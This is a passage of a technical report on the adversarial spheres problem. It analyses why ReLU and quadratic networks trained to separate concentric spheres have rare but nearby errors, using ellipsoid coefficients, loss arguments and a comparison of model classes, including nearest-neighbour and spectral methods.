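The search shows how far away errors are, but not why training produces them there. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found errors whose positions they could predict from the training data. They used spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in n = 1000 dimensions and a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width m = 100,000. The network had about 100 million weights, or more than 1,500 for each example in their largest training set.

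They varied N from about 4,000 to 65,000 and trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. They stopped training once the network classified 99 percent of the training points by a wide margin. The natural error fell roughly as 1/√N. Yet even with about 60,000 training points, the network misclassified every one of them when it was shifted along its radius onto the other sphere.

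Plots of the boundary near pairs of training points show that it bent around each training point far enough to take in the matching point on the other sphere. The network therefore misclassified the matching points, although nobody had trained it to do so. Near random test points, the boundary was irregular but usually stayed between the spheres.

Nagarajan and Kolter were mainly interested in what this meant for learning theory. Uniform convergence is the standard way to prove that a classifier will do about as well on new data as on its training data. Such a proof may exclude a small fraction of unlucky data sets. For each remaining data set, the same bound must limit the difference between error on that set and natural error for every classifier that training might produce. Because the data are uniform on each sphere, a moved training set is just as likely to be drawn as the original,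 so the moved sets of most classifiers cannot be excluded. A classifier with almost no natural error gets every point in its own moved set wrong, so the bound can be no better than almost 1.

Nagarajan explains in a thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), that the misclassified set in this argument has to correspond to the training examples. Errors found by searching the sphere would not have been enough, because they would not look like a fresh random sample.

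Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations. They suggest that one part of the learned weights captures the real difference between the classes and decides the answer on most inputs, while another part reflects accidental features of the training set. The second part hardly affects random test points, but it distorts the boundary in rare places that change with the training set.

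Their appendix gives an extreme, artificial example of a learner that labels every point correctly except the exact negatives of its training points. Its natural error is zero because a random input has zero probability of being one of these finitely many points. Storing the exceptions takes on the order of N × n parameters, so only an overparametrized classifier could store them.

Such errors depend entirely on the sample, but they are not close to typical inputs. If a classifier on the two spheres with n = 1000 erred only at 65,000 moved training points, a random point on the inner sphere would typically be about 1.3 from the nearest error. A real ReLU network also misclassifies a small region around each clear mistake, because its output changes continuously. Nagarajan and Kolter did not measure the size of these regions or their distance from random inputs. Their experiment shows that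 the training sample helps determine where the errors are, but not that these errors cause a high adversarial error.

The effect weakened when N became too large for the size of the network, and it vanished when the outer sphere had radius 2. The network that Gilmer and colleagues tested had about 1.5 million weights and saw 50 million points once each, so memorization of individual training points is unlikely to explain its errors.

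### The output bias and the reply

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the moved-point errors to one part of the network. A bias is a constant that a network adds to a unit's input or to its output. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t. The sign of the output determines the label, so the label is the same along each ray from the origin. Such a network would therefore give every moved point the same label as before the move.

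A bias on the output allows the sign to change along a ray. Bachmann and colleagues worked out when it does for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, with the target +1 for the inner sphere and −1 for the outer one. If f is the network's output, then

f(tx) = t · f(x) + β²(1 − t) · γ

where β sets the size of the output bias at the start of training, and γ is a number that depends on the training set but not on x.

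A training point on the inner sphere has f(x) = 1 after training. Moving it to the outer sphere means setting t = R, and the new classification is correct only if f(tx) is negative, which requires β²γ > R/(R − 1). A point moved inward has t = 1/R and needs β²γ > 1/(R − 1). If the two classes are equally common, accuracy on the moved points jumps from zero to one half and then to one as β²γ grows. For R = 1.1, the jumps come at β²γ = 10 and β²γ = 11.

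More data helps because γ grows with N. For a kernel (a function that describes how similarly the network treats two inputs) averaged over training sets, β²γ approaches (R + 1)/(R − 1), which is 21 for R = 1.1 and above both thresholds for any R. Under the same approximation, the number of samples needed to classify every moved point correctly is proportional to R³/(R − 1)² for large N and fixed β. Spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 therefore need about 17 times as many samples as spheres of radius 1 and 2, which is consistent with the effect disappearing at radius 2.

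Bachmann and colleagues checked the theory on spheres of radius 1 and 1.11 in 100 dimensions and found the jumps at the predicted sample sizes. They also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of width 1000. A larger initial output bias gave it perfect accuracy on the moved points without extra data.

They tried another remedy, based on separating a simple part of the network from a noisy one. They kept only the component of the learned function that best matched the labels. This component classified the test data perfectly but still misclassified the moved points when N was small.

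They conclude that the effect comes from combining data in which only the length of the input matters with an architecture that favours angles over length. In their view, it neither reveals a deeper flaw in neural networks nor carries over directly to other data. This convincingly explains the moved points but does not settle what causes the on-sphere errors. Their formula connects points on the same ray, while an on-sphere perturbation moves the input to a different ray without changing its length. A network could label every moved training point correctly and still make errors elsewhere on the sphere. Their diagnosis may still be relevant, since a network can only make on-sphere errors if its output depends on the angle.

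### Few replications

Few researchers have repeated the experiment with ReLU networks at n = 500, and there appear to be no replications from 2025 or 2026. Most later work uses the data set for other purposes, often in far fewer dimensions.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reproduced the data set and the network with two hidden layers, but its published plots are two-dimensional. The training data covered only half of each circle. In the missing regions, the ordinary network's boundary flattened and sagged, while a network with one-bit weights kept a rounder one. The plots illustrate how a boundary can be wrong where there are no training points, which in high dimensions is almost everywhere.

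Batch normalisation may have contributed to the fragility of the main network. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues argue in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) that batch normalisation discards information about distances between inputs because it standardises each batch separately. In their tests on photographs of house numbers, it raised ordinary accuracy from 92.6 to 94.5 percent but lowered accuracy under a Euclidean attack from 22.0 to 1.6 percent.

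They also trained the architecture of Gilmer and colleagues on the spheres, but only with n = 2 and N = 500. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network learned quickly without batch normalisation but failed to train with it. At a lower rate, both versions fitted the training data perfectly. On test points with added random noise, the version with batch normalisation was 94.83 percent accurate and the version without it 96.06 percent. The norm rule would score about 98.3 percent with this noise. The version with batch normalisation did worse, as expected, but two dimensions lack the concentration of measure that would put rare errors close to most points. How much batch normalisation contributed to the distance of 0.18 at n = 500 remains untested.

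Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues used the spheres in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) to study a hand-built classifier that measures the norm of only some of the coordinates. An attacker can fool it by shrinking those coordinates of an outer point until their norm falls below the threshold, then enlarging the ignored ones until the total norm is back at R. This produces errors on the sphere without a search, but a hand-built example is not evidence about what ReLU networks learn.

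*Distance Learner* (Chetan and Kwatra, 2022) comes closest to a replication in high dimensions. Chetan and Kwatra placed concentric spheres of lower dimension inside a space of up to about 500 dimensions and again found adversarial examples for a standard classifier with near-perfect accuracy. A network trained to predict the distance to each sphere was much more robust. Their results are hard to compare with an on-sphere distance of 0.18 because their spheres do not fill all the dimensions of the space, so an attacker can also push a point in directions that no training point occupies.

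Recent work has mostly turned to theory, as in Zhao's restatement of the sphere bound, or to images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the dimension by using the same images at different resolutions. They found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the resolution rose, but could not determine whether this came from the data's geometry or the networks' architecture.

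## The quadratic network, where every mistake can be computed

The boundary of a ReLU network with 1.5 million weights is too irregular to describe with a usable formula, so finding its errors requires a search. The quadratic network that Gilmer and colleagues trained alongside it has an ellipsoid as its boundary. From the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, we can calculate whether the network makes any errors, roughly how often, and how far they are from a given input.

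### From weights to an ellipsoid

The network has one hidden layer of m units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The network then adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a number b:

f(x) = w · ‖Wx‖² + b

W is the m × n matrix of hidden weights, and a positive output means "outer". With m = 1000 and n = 500, the network has 500,002 parameters.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ stretches each axis by a factor sᵢ, called a singular value. Since U does not change lengths, ‖Wx‖ equals ‖ΣVᵀx‖. With z = Vᵀx, which is the input seen from rotated axes, the output becomes

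f(x) = w · Σ sᵢ²zᵢ² + b

Any working solution of the task has a positive w and a negative b. Dividing by −b does not change the sign of the output, so the network's label depends only on the sign of

Σ αᵢzᵢ² − 1, where αᵢ = w·sᵢ²/(−b)

The boundary, where this expression is zero, is an ellipsoid centred on the origin with half-axes of length 1/√αᵢ. Rotating the spheres leaves them unchanged, so z has the same distribution as x and the rotation does not affect the error rate.

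The half-million weights therefore affect the network's output only through the symmetric matrix WᵀW, which contains 125,250 separate numbers at n = 500. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) analyze such networks for Gaussian inputs and real-valued labels. They prove that once m is at least n, extra width does not change the test error that training reaches, as long as the penalty on large weights is adjusted to match.

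### When the network is perfect

On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so Σ αᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the coefficients. Its largest possible value is the largest αᵢ, which it takes at the two points where the sphere meets that axis. The network therefore has errors on the inner sphere exactly when some αᵢ is above 1. On the outer sphere the sum is R² times a weighted average, and errors exist exactly when some αᵢ is below 1/R². The network is perfect if and only if every coefficient satisfies

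1/R² ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1

For R = 1.3 the range is 0.592 to 1, so every half-axis of the ellipsoid is between 1 and 1.3 long. The norm rule with threshold 1.15 has all coefficients equal to 0.756.

A single coefficient outside this range proves that errors exist and shows where to find one, even when random tests and gradient searches find none. The error nearest to a given inner point z has coordinates proportional to zᵢ/(1 − tαᵢ), where t is chosen so that this error lies on the boundary.

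### The natural error

A coefficient outside the range guarantees errors, but they may be extremely rare. To estimate how rare, write a random inner point as u/‖u‖, where u has n independent standard normal coordinates. The network errs when Σ αᵢuᵢ² exceeds ‖u‖², that is, when

X = Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0

X is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal when n is large. Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, which gives

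mean = Σ (αᵢ − 1), variance = 2 Σ (αᵢ − 1)²

The estimated error on the inner sphere is Φ(mean/σ), where σ is the standard deviation. The mean is negative in a working network, so this error is small. For the outer sphere, αᵢ − 1 becomes R²αᵢ − 1, and the estimated error is the probability that the sum is negative.

These formulas come from the appendix of the 2018 paper. The proposition in the main text omits the square on σ and reverses a sign, so taken literally it would give a good network an error rate near 1.

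It helps to rewrite the estimate in terms of the average coefficient ᾱ and the standard deviation s of the coefficients. The average of X lies below zero by

√(n/2) · (1 − ᾱ)/√((1 − ᾱ)² + s²)

standard deviations. If ᾱ and s stay fixed, this grows like √n. In high dimensions the coefficients can therefore vary a great deal while the natural error stays tiny, as long as their average is right. Gilmer and colleagues describe the network as adding up incorrect numbers and obtaining the correct answer.

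### An ellipsoid with every coefficient wrong

Let n = 500, and set 250 of the coefficients to 0.296 and the other 250 to 1.296. All of them are outside the permitted range, but their average is 0.796, the middle of that range. No one trained this network, and the numbers that follow are this report's own calculations from the formulas above.

On the inner sphere, X has mean −102 and standard deviation 17.1. Zero is 6.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated natural error is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. On the outer sphere, it is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

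The error rate in this example can also be computed exactly. Let B be the share of a point's squared length that falls in the 250 coordinates with the larger coefficient. On the inner sphere, Σ αᵢzᵢ² equals 0.296 + B, so the network errs when B is above 0.704. B follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 125, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.032. The probability that B exceeds 0.704 is about 8 × 10⁻¹², and the error probability on the outer sphere is nearly the same. A test on 20 million random points would almost certainly find no errors.

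An attacker, however, only has to raise B from about 0.5 to 0.704. To do that, the attacker shrinks the 250 coordinates with the smaller coefficient and enlarges the others, keeping the norm at 1. This rotates the point by 12 degrees and moves it a distance of 0.21. The table gives the resulting adversarial error on the inner sphere.

| Perturbation radius | Adversarial error on the inner sphere |
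|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.15 | 3% |
| 0.18 | 17% |
| 0.21 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 90% |

The distance of 0.21 does not depend on the dimension n. At a typical point, Σ αᵢzᵢ² changes at a rate of 2s in the steepest direction along the sphere, so the nearest error is roughly (1 − ᾱ)/(2s) away. The natural error, however, falls rapidly as n grows. With the same two coefficients, it is about 2 percent at n = 50, 8 × 10⁻¹² at n = 500 and around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at n = 5000. Adding dimensions to an ellipsoid of fixed proportions therefore makes errors too rare for random testing to find, without bringing them any closer.

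A single cap with the same probability would be farther from a typical point, at about 0.30. A quadratic network cannot produce a single cap because it gives x and −x the same output, so if one is an error, the other is too. When two or more coefficients exceed 1, the errors on the inner sphere form one connected region, and Gilmer and colleagues offer this as some intuition for why their quadratic networks came close to the cap bound. But by the formulas above, an ellipsoid with many moderately wrong coefficients should fall about 30 percent short of that bound.

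### How far to trust the estimate

In this example the normal estimate was too high by a factor of about 150, but it can also be far too low. Suppose one coefficient is 3 and the other 499 are 0.8. The network then errs on the inner sphere when the first coordinate is above 0.30 or below −0.30, which happens with probability about 5 × 10⁻¹². The normal estimate is 10⁻⁴⁵. It is too low because a single large term dominates the tail of the sum, and the central limit theorem does not apply there.

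Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that they use the approximation far out in the tail, where its accuracy is unclear. The approximation agreed with the error rates that were high enough to measure. They also tried to prove a true upper bound with concentration inequalities, but the bounds were too weak to be of interest.

X is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, called a generalized chi-square variable, and there are better methods for estimating its probabilities. *Quadratic Forms in Gaussian Random Variables Theoretical Results and Applications* (2026) recommends the saddlepoint approximation for probabilities below 10⁻⁸, and *New methods to compute the generalized chi-square distribution* (2024) develops methods for computing extremely small probabilities in every tail. Anyone with the trained coefficients could use these methods to replace the published estimates, which are best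 read as rough orders of magnitude.

### What training produced

Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network at n = 500 with 1000 hidden units, twice as many as it needs, and otherwise used the same setup as for the ReLU network. With new points in every batch, training reached a perfect solution. All 500 coefficients ended up in the permitted range, so the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere.

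When trained on a fixed set of N = 10⁶ points, the network again made no errors on ten million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. One version of the paper reports 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰. The run shown in the paper's histogram had 394 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹. The text gives the size of that run's training set as a million points, but the figure's caption gives 100,000.

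*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) cites the error rate of 10⁻²⁰ together with an adversarial error of one half at a radius of about 0.18. But if the natural error on the inner sphere is 10⁻²⁰ by the normal estimate, the formulas above put a typical point about 0.36 from the nearest error, twice that radius. The 2018 paper gives 0.18 as the average distance for its ReLU network, so Głuch and Urbanke may have combined results from two networks.

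A million examples can fail to determine the 125,250 unknown numbers, because each label in the spheres task is only "inner" or "outer". A label shows only whether Σ αᵢzᵢ² should be below or above 1 at that point, and an ellipsoid with badly wrong coefficients can satisfy a million such conditions. For the network in the worked example, the chance that a million random points include even one error is about 8 in a million. When the labels are noiseless real numbers, as in the setting of Erba and colleagues, about n²/2 examples, or 125,000 at n = 500, are enough to recover a full-rank target exactly.

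Random weights come close to solving the task. When the entries of W are independent random numbers, the eigenvalues of WᵀW follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which Erba and colleagues use for their target networks. With m = 1000 and n = 500, the standard deviation of the coefficients is 0.71 times their average. Suppose we leave these weights untrained and fit only the single number b, so that the average coefficient is 0.796. By the normal estimate, this network errs on about 4 in 100 million inputs, although about 390 of its 500 coefficients are wrong. A typical inner point is about 0.18 from an error. A test on 20 million points would have roughly an even chance of finding no errors.

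The simple boundary also matters to an attacker who can only ask the network for labels. Głuch and Urbanke point out that an ellipsoid has on the order of n² parameters, which suggests that about that many queries would be enough to reconstruct and attack it. They also argue that an attacker needs some queries, because the ellipsoid's orientation depends on training data the attacker does not know. For a simplified model in which the errors form one randomly rotated cap covering 1 percent of a sphere, they prove that an attacker needs at least on the order of n queries to come close to the best possible attack. They conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack.

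### Why the average loss permits wrong coefficients

Gilmer and colleagues also started training from a perfect solution. At the start, the network gave the label "outer" a probability of 0.0016 on the inner sphere and 0.9994 on the outer one, which corresponds to a spherical boundary with a radius of almost exactly 1.15. Training reduced the average test loss, but the worst loss anywhere on the spheres rose rapidly, and the number of wrong coefficients grew at a similar rate. After 1000 steps, a search could find adversarial examples again.

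With batches of 50, those 1000 steps used at most 50,000 of the million training points. The network trained on hardly any points more than once, so memorization of repeated examples cannot explain the damage.

The explanation lies in what training minimises. The loss on an inner point is log(1 + e^f) and the loss on an outer point is log(1 + e^(−f)), where f is the output. Both are positive even when the label is right, and they shrink as the output moves farther to the correct side. Write the output as

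f(x) = κ · (Σ αᵢzᵢ² − 1)

where κ = −b sets its scale. Increasing κ while keeping the coefficients fixed makes the network more confident everywhere without moving the boundary. The table compares a perfect network at κ = 20 with the ellipsoid from the worked example at κ = 30. These numbers are again calculations, not training results.

| | Perfect network, κ = 20 | Wrong ellipsoid, κ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
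| Coefficients | all 0.796 | half 0.296, half 1.296 |
| Average loss over both spheres | 0.0089 | 0.0018 |
| Largest loss on either sphere | 0.017 | 15 |

The wrong ellipsoid has an average loss five times lower than the first network's, but a worst loss almost 900 times higher. Its high losses occur on such a tiny part of the spheres that they add almost nothing to the average. Training that minimizes only the average loss can therefore move from the first network to the second while that average steadily falls.

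With enough training, a wrong ellipsoid that labels all of a million training points correctly can eventually reach as low an average training loss as a perfect one. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that when some classifier of the chosen form labels every training point correctly, no finite weights minimize this kind of loss, and driving it toward zero requires ever larger weights. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) adds that scaling up any solution that separates the training data sends the loss to zero. Both works discuss models that are linear in their parameters, and the same reasoning about the loss applies to the quadratic network because it is linear in the entries of WᵀW.

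The coefficients move apart because each training step uses a small batch. Training on an inner point lowers the output, mostly along that point's direction, and training on an outer point raises it along that point's direction. Over the whole distribution, these effects are equal in every direction and would change all the coefficients together. But a batch of 50 points spans at most 50 of the 500 dimensions, so each step changes the output more in some directions than in others.

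Minimizing the average loss over the full distribution weakly counteracts this. For a fixed κ and a fixed average coefficient, the average loss is lowest when all coefficients are equal, because the loss is convex in the output and random variation in the output therefore raises the average loss. In the example with κ = 30, making the coefficients equal would lower the average loss on the inner sphere from 0.0034 to 0.0022. With unlimited new data, the random pushes cancel over time and this small advantage remains, but they do not cancel fully with a fixed sample, because the sample is slightly uneven and training can lower its loss by fitting the unevenness.

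This account fits both training results, although Gilmer and colleagues did not test it directly. It also explains how the network trained on new data could become perfect without examples of its own mistakes. Once the natural error rate is down to 10⁻¹¹, 50 million points contain only 0.0005 errors on average. Training must therefore have corrected the coefficients mainly through points that the network already labelled correctly.

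### Low error while ignoring half of the input

A perfect quadratic network needs at least n hidden units. With m < n hidden units, W has at most m nonzero singular values, so at least n − m of the coefficients are zero. The network's output doesn't depend on those directions, so its boundary extends infinitely along them. Zero is below 0.592, so the network must have errors on the outer sphere.

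Gilmer and colleagues asked how many directions a network can ignore and still be accurate. They considered a simplified classifier that sums the squares of only k of the n coordinates and compares the sum with the best threshold. The normal estimate gives the fraction k/n that the classifier needs to be accurate.

| Dimension n | Share needed for an error of 10⁻⁶ | Share needed for an error of 10⁻¹⁴ |
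|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 82% |
| 1000 | 42% | 67% |
| 2000 | 26% | 49% |
| 3000 | 19% | 38% |
| 5000 | 12% | 27% |

The values come from the formula with R = 1.3. For an error of 10⁻¹⁴ at n = 3000, the formula gives 38 percent of the input, while the paper's own example uses a more cautious figure of half.

The number of coordinates needed hardly grows once n is large. About 1,800 are enough for an estimated error of 10⁻¹⁴ in any dimension, and about 690 for 10⁻⁶. The classifier is in effect estimating a total from a sample, and as in an opinion poll, the accuracy depends much more on the size of the sample than on the size of the population. Zero error requires n units, so the number needed for it grows without limit as the dimension increases.

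A trained network showed the same behaviour. It had 1000 hidden units at n = 2000, half the number a perfect classifier needs, yet its estimated error was 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. The simplified classifier that uses half of the coordinates would have an estimated error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ on both spheres. The trained network's two error rates lie on either side of this value, as expected if its threshold favoured the inner sphere.

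So a network can be too small to be perfect and still pass any random test anyone could run, but it would not be robust. For the simplified classifier at n = 2000, a typical inner point is about 0.13 from an error, because an attacker only needs to shift some of the point's length from the half of the coordinates the classifier ignores to the half it uses. An experimenter who chose the network's width by test accuracy would have no reason to double it.

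Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, trained a smaller quadratic network with the same limitation, using n = 100, 90 hidden units and spheres of radius 0.8 and 1.0. After 64 million training points, the error rate on 100,000 test points was below one in 10,000. To fool the network, they took an inner point, kept its components in the 90 visible directions fixed and enlarged those in the other ten until the point reached the outer sphere. The output did not change, so the network still classified the point as inner.

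They report that the more familiar attack, a small change that alters the network's answer but not the true label, was hard to carry out on this network. Such errors must still exist on the outer sphere, because ten of the network's coefficients are zero and it ignores the corresponding directions. An attacker can reach these errors by shifting an outer point's length into those directions.

The same rule about coefficients explains a result in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, which uses a hand-built classifier that ignores 10 of 500 coordinates. Attacks that change the classifier's answer but not the true label worked only from the outer sphere, and attacks that change the true label but not the answer worked only from the inner one. Ten of the classifier's coefficients are zero and the rest are at most 1, so all of its errors are on the outer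 sphere. The first kind of attack reaches them by moving along that sphere, and the second by moving outward from the inner one. If the classifier's threshold is at norm 1.15, its natural error rate on the outer sphere is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, and a typical outer point is about 0.44 from the nearest error.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested a classifier that ignores just one coordinate and confirmed that it can score perfectly on random samples from the spheres. They blame the cross-entropy loss, of which the loss above is the two-class version. It rewards a network for using enough of the input to predict the label, but not for using everything in the input that bears on the label. They found the same weakness in a trained network of another kind, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its final layer. On spheres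 of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions it was 100 percent accurate, yet they could move any inner point to the outer sphere without changing the network's prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the part of the final layer that the first one had ignored, did not fail in this way on the altered points, so the network still contained the information needed to label them correctly.

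## Which model classes solve the spheres robustly

A quadratic network needs at least n hidden units to label both spheres perfectly, so whether the spheres are hard depends partly on the functions a learner can choose from. This is consistent with Bubeck and colleagues' objection that the hardness comes from the network structure. Their counterexample is a linear model that takes the norm as its input.

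The objection leaves open what was wrong with the trained networks. They may have been unable to represent a robust solution, or training may have failed to find one they could represent. A different architecture would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

### What the norm adds

The model in the objection is linear only after the norm is computed. A linear classifier on the raw coordinates labels a point "outer" when its position along a chosen direction exceeds a cutoff. On both spheres these positions are centred on zero and differ only in spread, so even the best cutoff mislabels about 47 percent of inputs in any high dimension. Adding the sum of the squared coordinates as an input reduces the error to zero.

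Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, make the same contrast with two circles in the plane. Adding x₁² + x₂² as a third coordinate puts the circles at different heights, so a flat surface can separate them however small the gap is. A ReLU network working in the original two dimensions must build its boundary from straight segments. It needs at least five for radii of 1 and 1.3, and the number grows without limit as the gap closes.

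So the objection relies on a feature that fits this task exactly, chosen by someone who already knows that only length matters. A better test is whether more general model classes also contain a robust solution.

### A ReLU network that makes no errors

ReLU networks can represent a perfect solution. The construction below was calculated for this report and is not a published result. It replaces the square of each coordinate t with a piecewise linear function q(t) and sums q over all 500 coordinates. The segments of q meet at knots at t = 0, ±0.04, ±0.12, ±0.36 and ±1.08, where q(t) = t².

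| Size of t | Slope of q | How far q can exceed t² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | 0.04 | by at most 0.0004 |
| 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.16 | by a factor of at most 4/3 |
| 0.12 to 0.36 | 0.48 | by a factor of at most 4/3 |
| 0.36 to 1.08 | 1.44 | by a factor of at most 4/3 |
| 1.08 to 1.3 | 2.38 | by less than 1 percent |

The factor 4/3 comes from the spacing of the knots. Between a knot at a and the next one at 3a, the segment is the line 4at − 3a². Its ratio to t² is largest at t = 1.5a, where the line equals 3a² and t² equals 2.25a². In the first segment, 0.04t exceeds t² by at most 0.0004, at t = 0.02.

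On the inner sphere no coordinate is larger than 1, so q(t) is at most (4/3)t² + 0.0004. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so the sum of q is at most 4/3 + 500 × 0.0004 ≈ 1.53.

The sum must stay above this value on the outer sphere. A straight line between two points of the curve t² never falls below the curve, so q(t) is at least t² up to 1.08. But an outer coordinate can be as large as 1.3, and continuing the fourth segment would put q below t² there. The steeper slope of 2.38 makes q(1.3) equal to 1.3² = 1.69. The sum of q on the outer sphere is then at least 1.69, and a cutoff of 1.6 separates the spheres without error.

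Each change of slope takes one ReLU unit for positive t and one for negative t. With five knot sizes, that is 10 units per coordinate, or 5,000 units in one hidden layer at n = 500. The network also tolerates any perturbation of length up to 0.02, on or off the sphere. Closer knots raise this tolerance to 0.14, almost the 0.15 of the norm rule, but require 36 units per coordinate, or 18,000 in all.

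The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained had narrower layers, but depth can make up for width. Their largest network, with eight hidden layers of 2000 units each, could represent a perfect classifier. Its first layer can use 1000 units to compute the positive and negative parts of every coordinate. The second can use 1500 units to compute each coordinate's absolute value and apply the knots at 0.04 and 0.12. The third can use 1000 units to apply the other two knots and one more to carry the running total. The remaining layers only need to pass the total on.

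The same layout does not fit into the smaller network, which has two hidden layers of 1000 units. It is not known whether other weights would make that network perfect.

Schmidt and colleagues conjectured that the difficulty on the spheres comes from the model class. The eight-layer network's class does contain a solution, so the conjecture cannot mean that none exists for this network. The network still made measurable errors when trained on small fixed samples, which means training found worse weights than the architecture allowed.

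### Counting linear pieces

One theorem seems to suggest the opposite. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the number of linear regions a ReLU network needs for a robust boundary between concentric spheres grows exponentially with the dimension. The network is linear within each region, so its boundary consists of flat pieces, at most one per region. Each piece must fit between the spheres, which limits its size, and together the pieces must enclose the inner sphere.

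The printed formula uses the radius midway between the spheres, but the proof requires the slightly smaller inner radius of the shell that may contain the boundary. With the smaller radius, a network without errors at n = 500 needs about 10⁴² regions, and one that tolerates perturbations of 0.14 needs about 10³⁶⁴.

A network can produce these numbers of regions with far fewer units. The 5000-unit network cuts each coordinate axis into 10 intervals, which gives it 10⁵⁰⁰ regions. A single layer of 1000 units can produce up to about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ regions in 500 dimensions, far more than an error-free network needs but too few for a tolerance of 0.14. The theorem therefore does not rule out an error-free network of the size that Gilmer and colleagues trained, but it shows that robustness can require a larger one.

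### Nearest neighbours and codimension

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. It fails on the spheres, even though it has no fixed architecture and can follow a boundary of any shape with enough data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* attributes this to the distances between points. At n = 500, two random outer points are typically 1.84 apart, while an outer point and an inner point are only 1.64 apart. Almost every outer point therefore has an inner point as its nearest neighbour and receives the wrong label. Inner points are classified correctly because other inner points are closer still, about 1.41 away.

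More data would help only in principle, because each sphere would need about 10¹⁶⁷ training points for a typical point on the outer sphere to have its nearest neighbour on that sphere. Unlike the failure of the trained networks, this one would show up immediately in random testing.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell nevertheless consider nearest neighbours a promising robust method. They prove that the classifier is correct everywhere within ε of the data if every point on the data surface has a training point within 2(g − ε), where g is half the gap between the classes. On the two spheres g is 0.15, so even for a tiny ε the condition requires a training point within 0.3 of every point. Covering the inner sphere this densely at n = 500 takes more than 10²⁶⁵ training points. Typical points need fewer because the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

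Their optimism comes from a different kind of data. They stress codimension, the dimension of the whole space minus that of the data surface. A circle in a 500-dimensional space has codimension 499, so an attacker can move off it in many directions that contain no training points. In one experiment they placed circles of radius 1 and 3 in spaces of increasing dimension and sampled 1000 points on each. Ordinary networks became steadily less robust as the codimension rose. At codimension 500, 93 percent of the perturbations from a one-step gradient attack were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. Nearest neighbours classified the altered points almost perfectly, as expected with such dense sampling.

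A second experiment, with two parallel planes, compared nearest neighbours with adversarial training, which fits a network to perturbed versions of its training points. After adversarial training on 450 points, the network still made errors within the perturbation radius used in training. Adversarial training improved with 6498 points, but nearest neighbours with 450 points still did better.

Codimension cannot explain the on-sphere errors, because a sphere in n dimensions has codimension 1 and an on-sphere perturbation does not use the one direction that leads off it. It is also impossible to sample a 499-dimensional sphere as densely as a circle. The two experiments therefore show a second source of adversarial examples, which persists even when a network labels the data surface perfectly.

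### Learning the norm from distances

The distances that defeat nearest neighbours also contain the answer. For an input x and a training point y,

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

In high dimensions the last term is usually small, so the distance to a point on the inner sphere is a noisy measurement of the norm of x. Nearest neighbours doesn't use this information, because it compares the distances with each other. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* compares them with a fixed threshold T instead.

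The method treats each data point as a node of a graph and joins two nodes when their distance is at most T. It then looks for features, numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, one per node, that change as little as possible along the edges. The first useful feature minimises

Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all joined pairs,

among assignments that add up to 0 and whose squares add up to 1. These conditions rule out giving every node the same number. The minimiser is an eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and further eigenvectors supply further features. If the graph falls into separate groups, the sum can be zero, and each group then has one constant value.

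For the spheres, the paper sets T = √2 + 2ε with ε = (R − 1)/8. When R = 1.3, ε is 0.0375 and T is about 1.49, which is above the typical distance between two inner points but below the typical distances between an inner and an outer point and between two outer points. The inner points therefore form one tightly connected group, and the outer points remain isolated. Moving a new input by ε changes each distance by at most ε, which is usually too little to cross the threshold. Training a linear model on these features then gives a nearly perfect robust classifier, though its guaranteed radius is only a quarter of the norm rule's.

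The guarantee holds for all but a share of points that is proportional to the number of training points and shrinks exponentially in n. With 1000 inner training points, about 2 percent of outer inputs are exceptions at n = 500 because they happen to lie within T of at least one of those training points. At n = 1000 the share is about four in a million. This method therefore becomes safer as the dimension rises, whereas the ReLU networks of Gilmer and colleagues had errors closer to typical inputs at n = 500 than at n = 100.

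The spectral method is not given the norm, which partly answers the complaint that the norm rule is tailored to the task. It still suits the spheres unusually well, because each class has its own typical distance between points. It also has to compute the distances between all pairs of points and the eigenvectors of a large matrix.

### Making an accurate classifier robust

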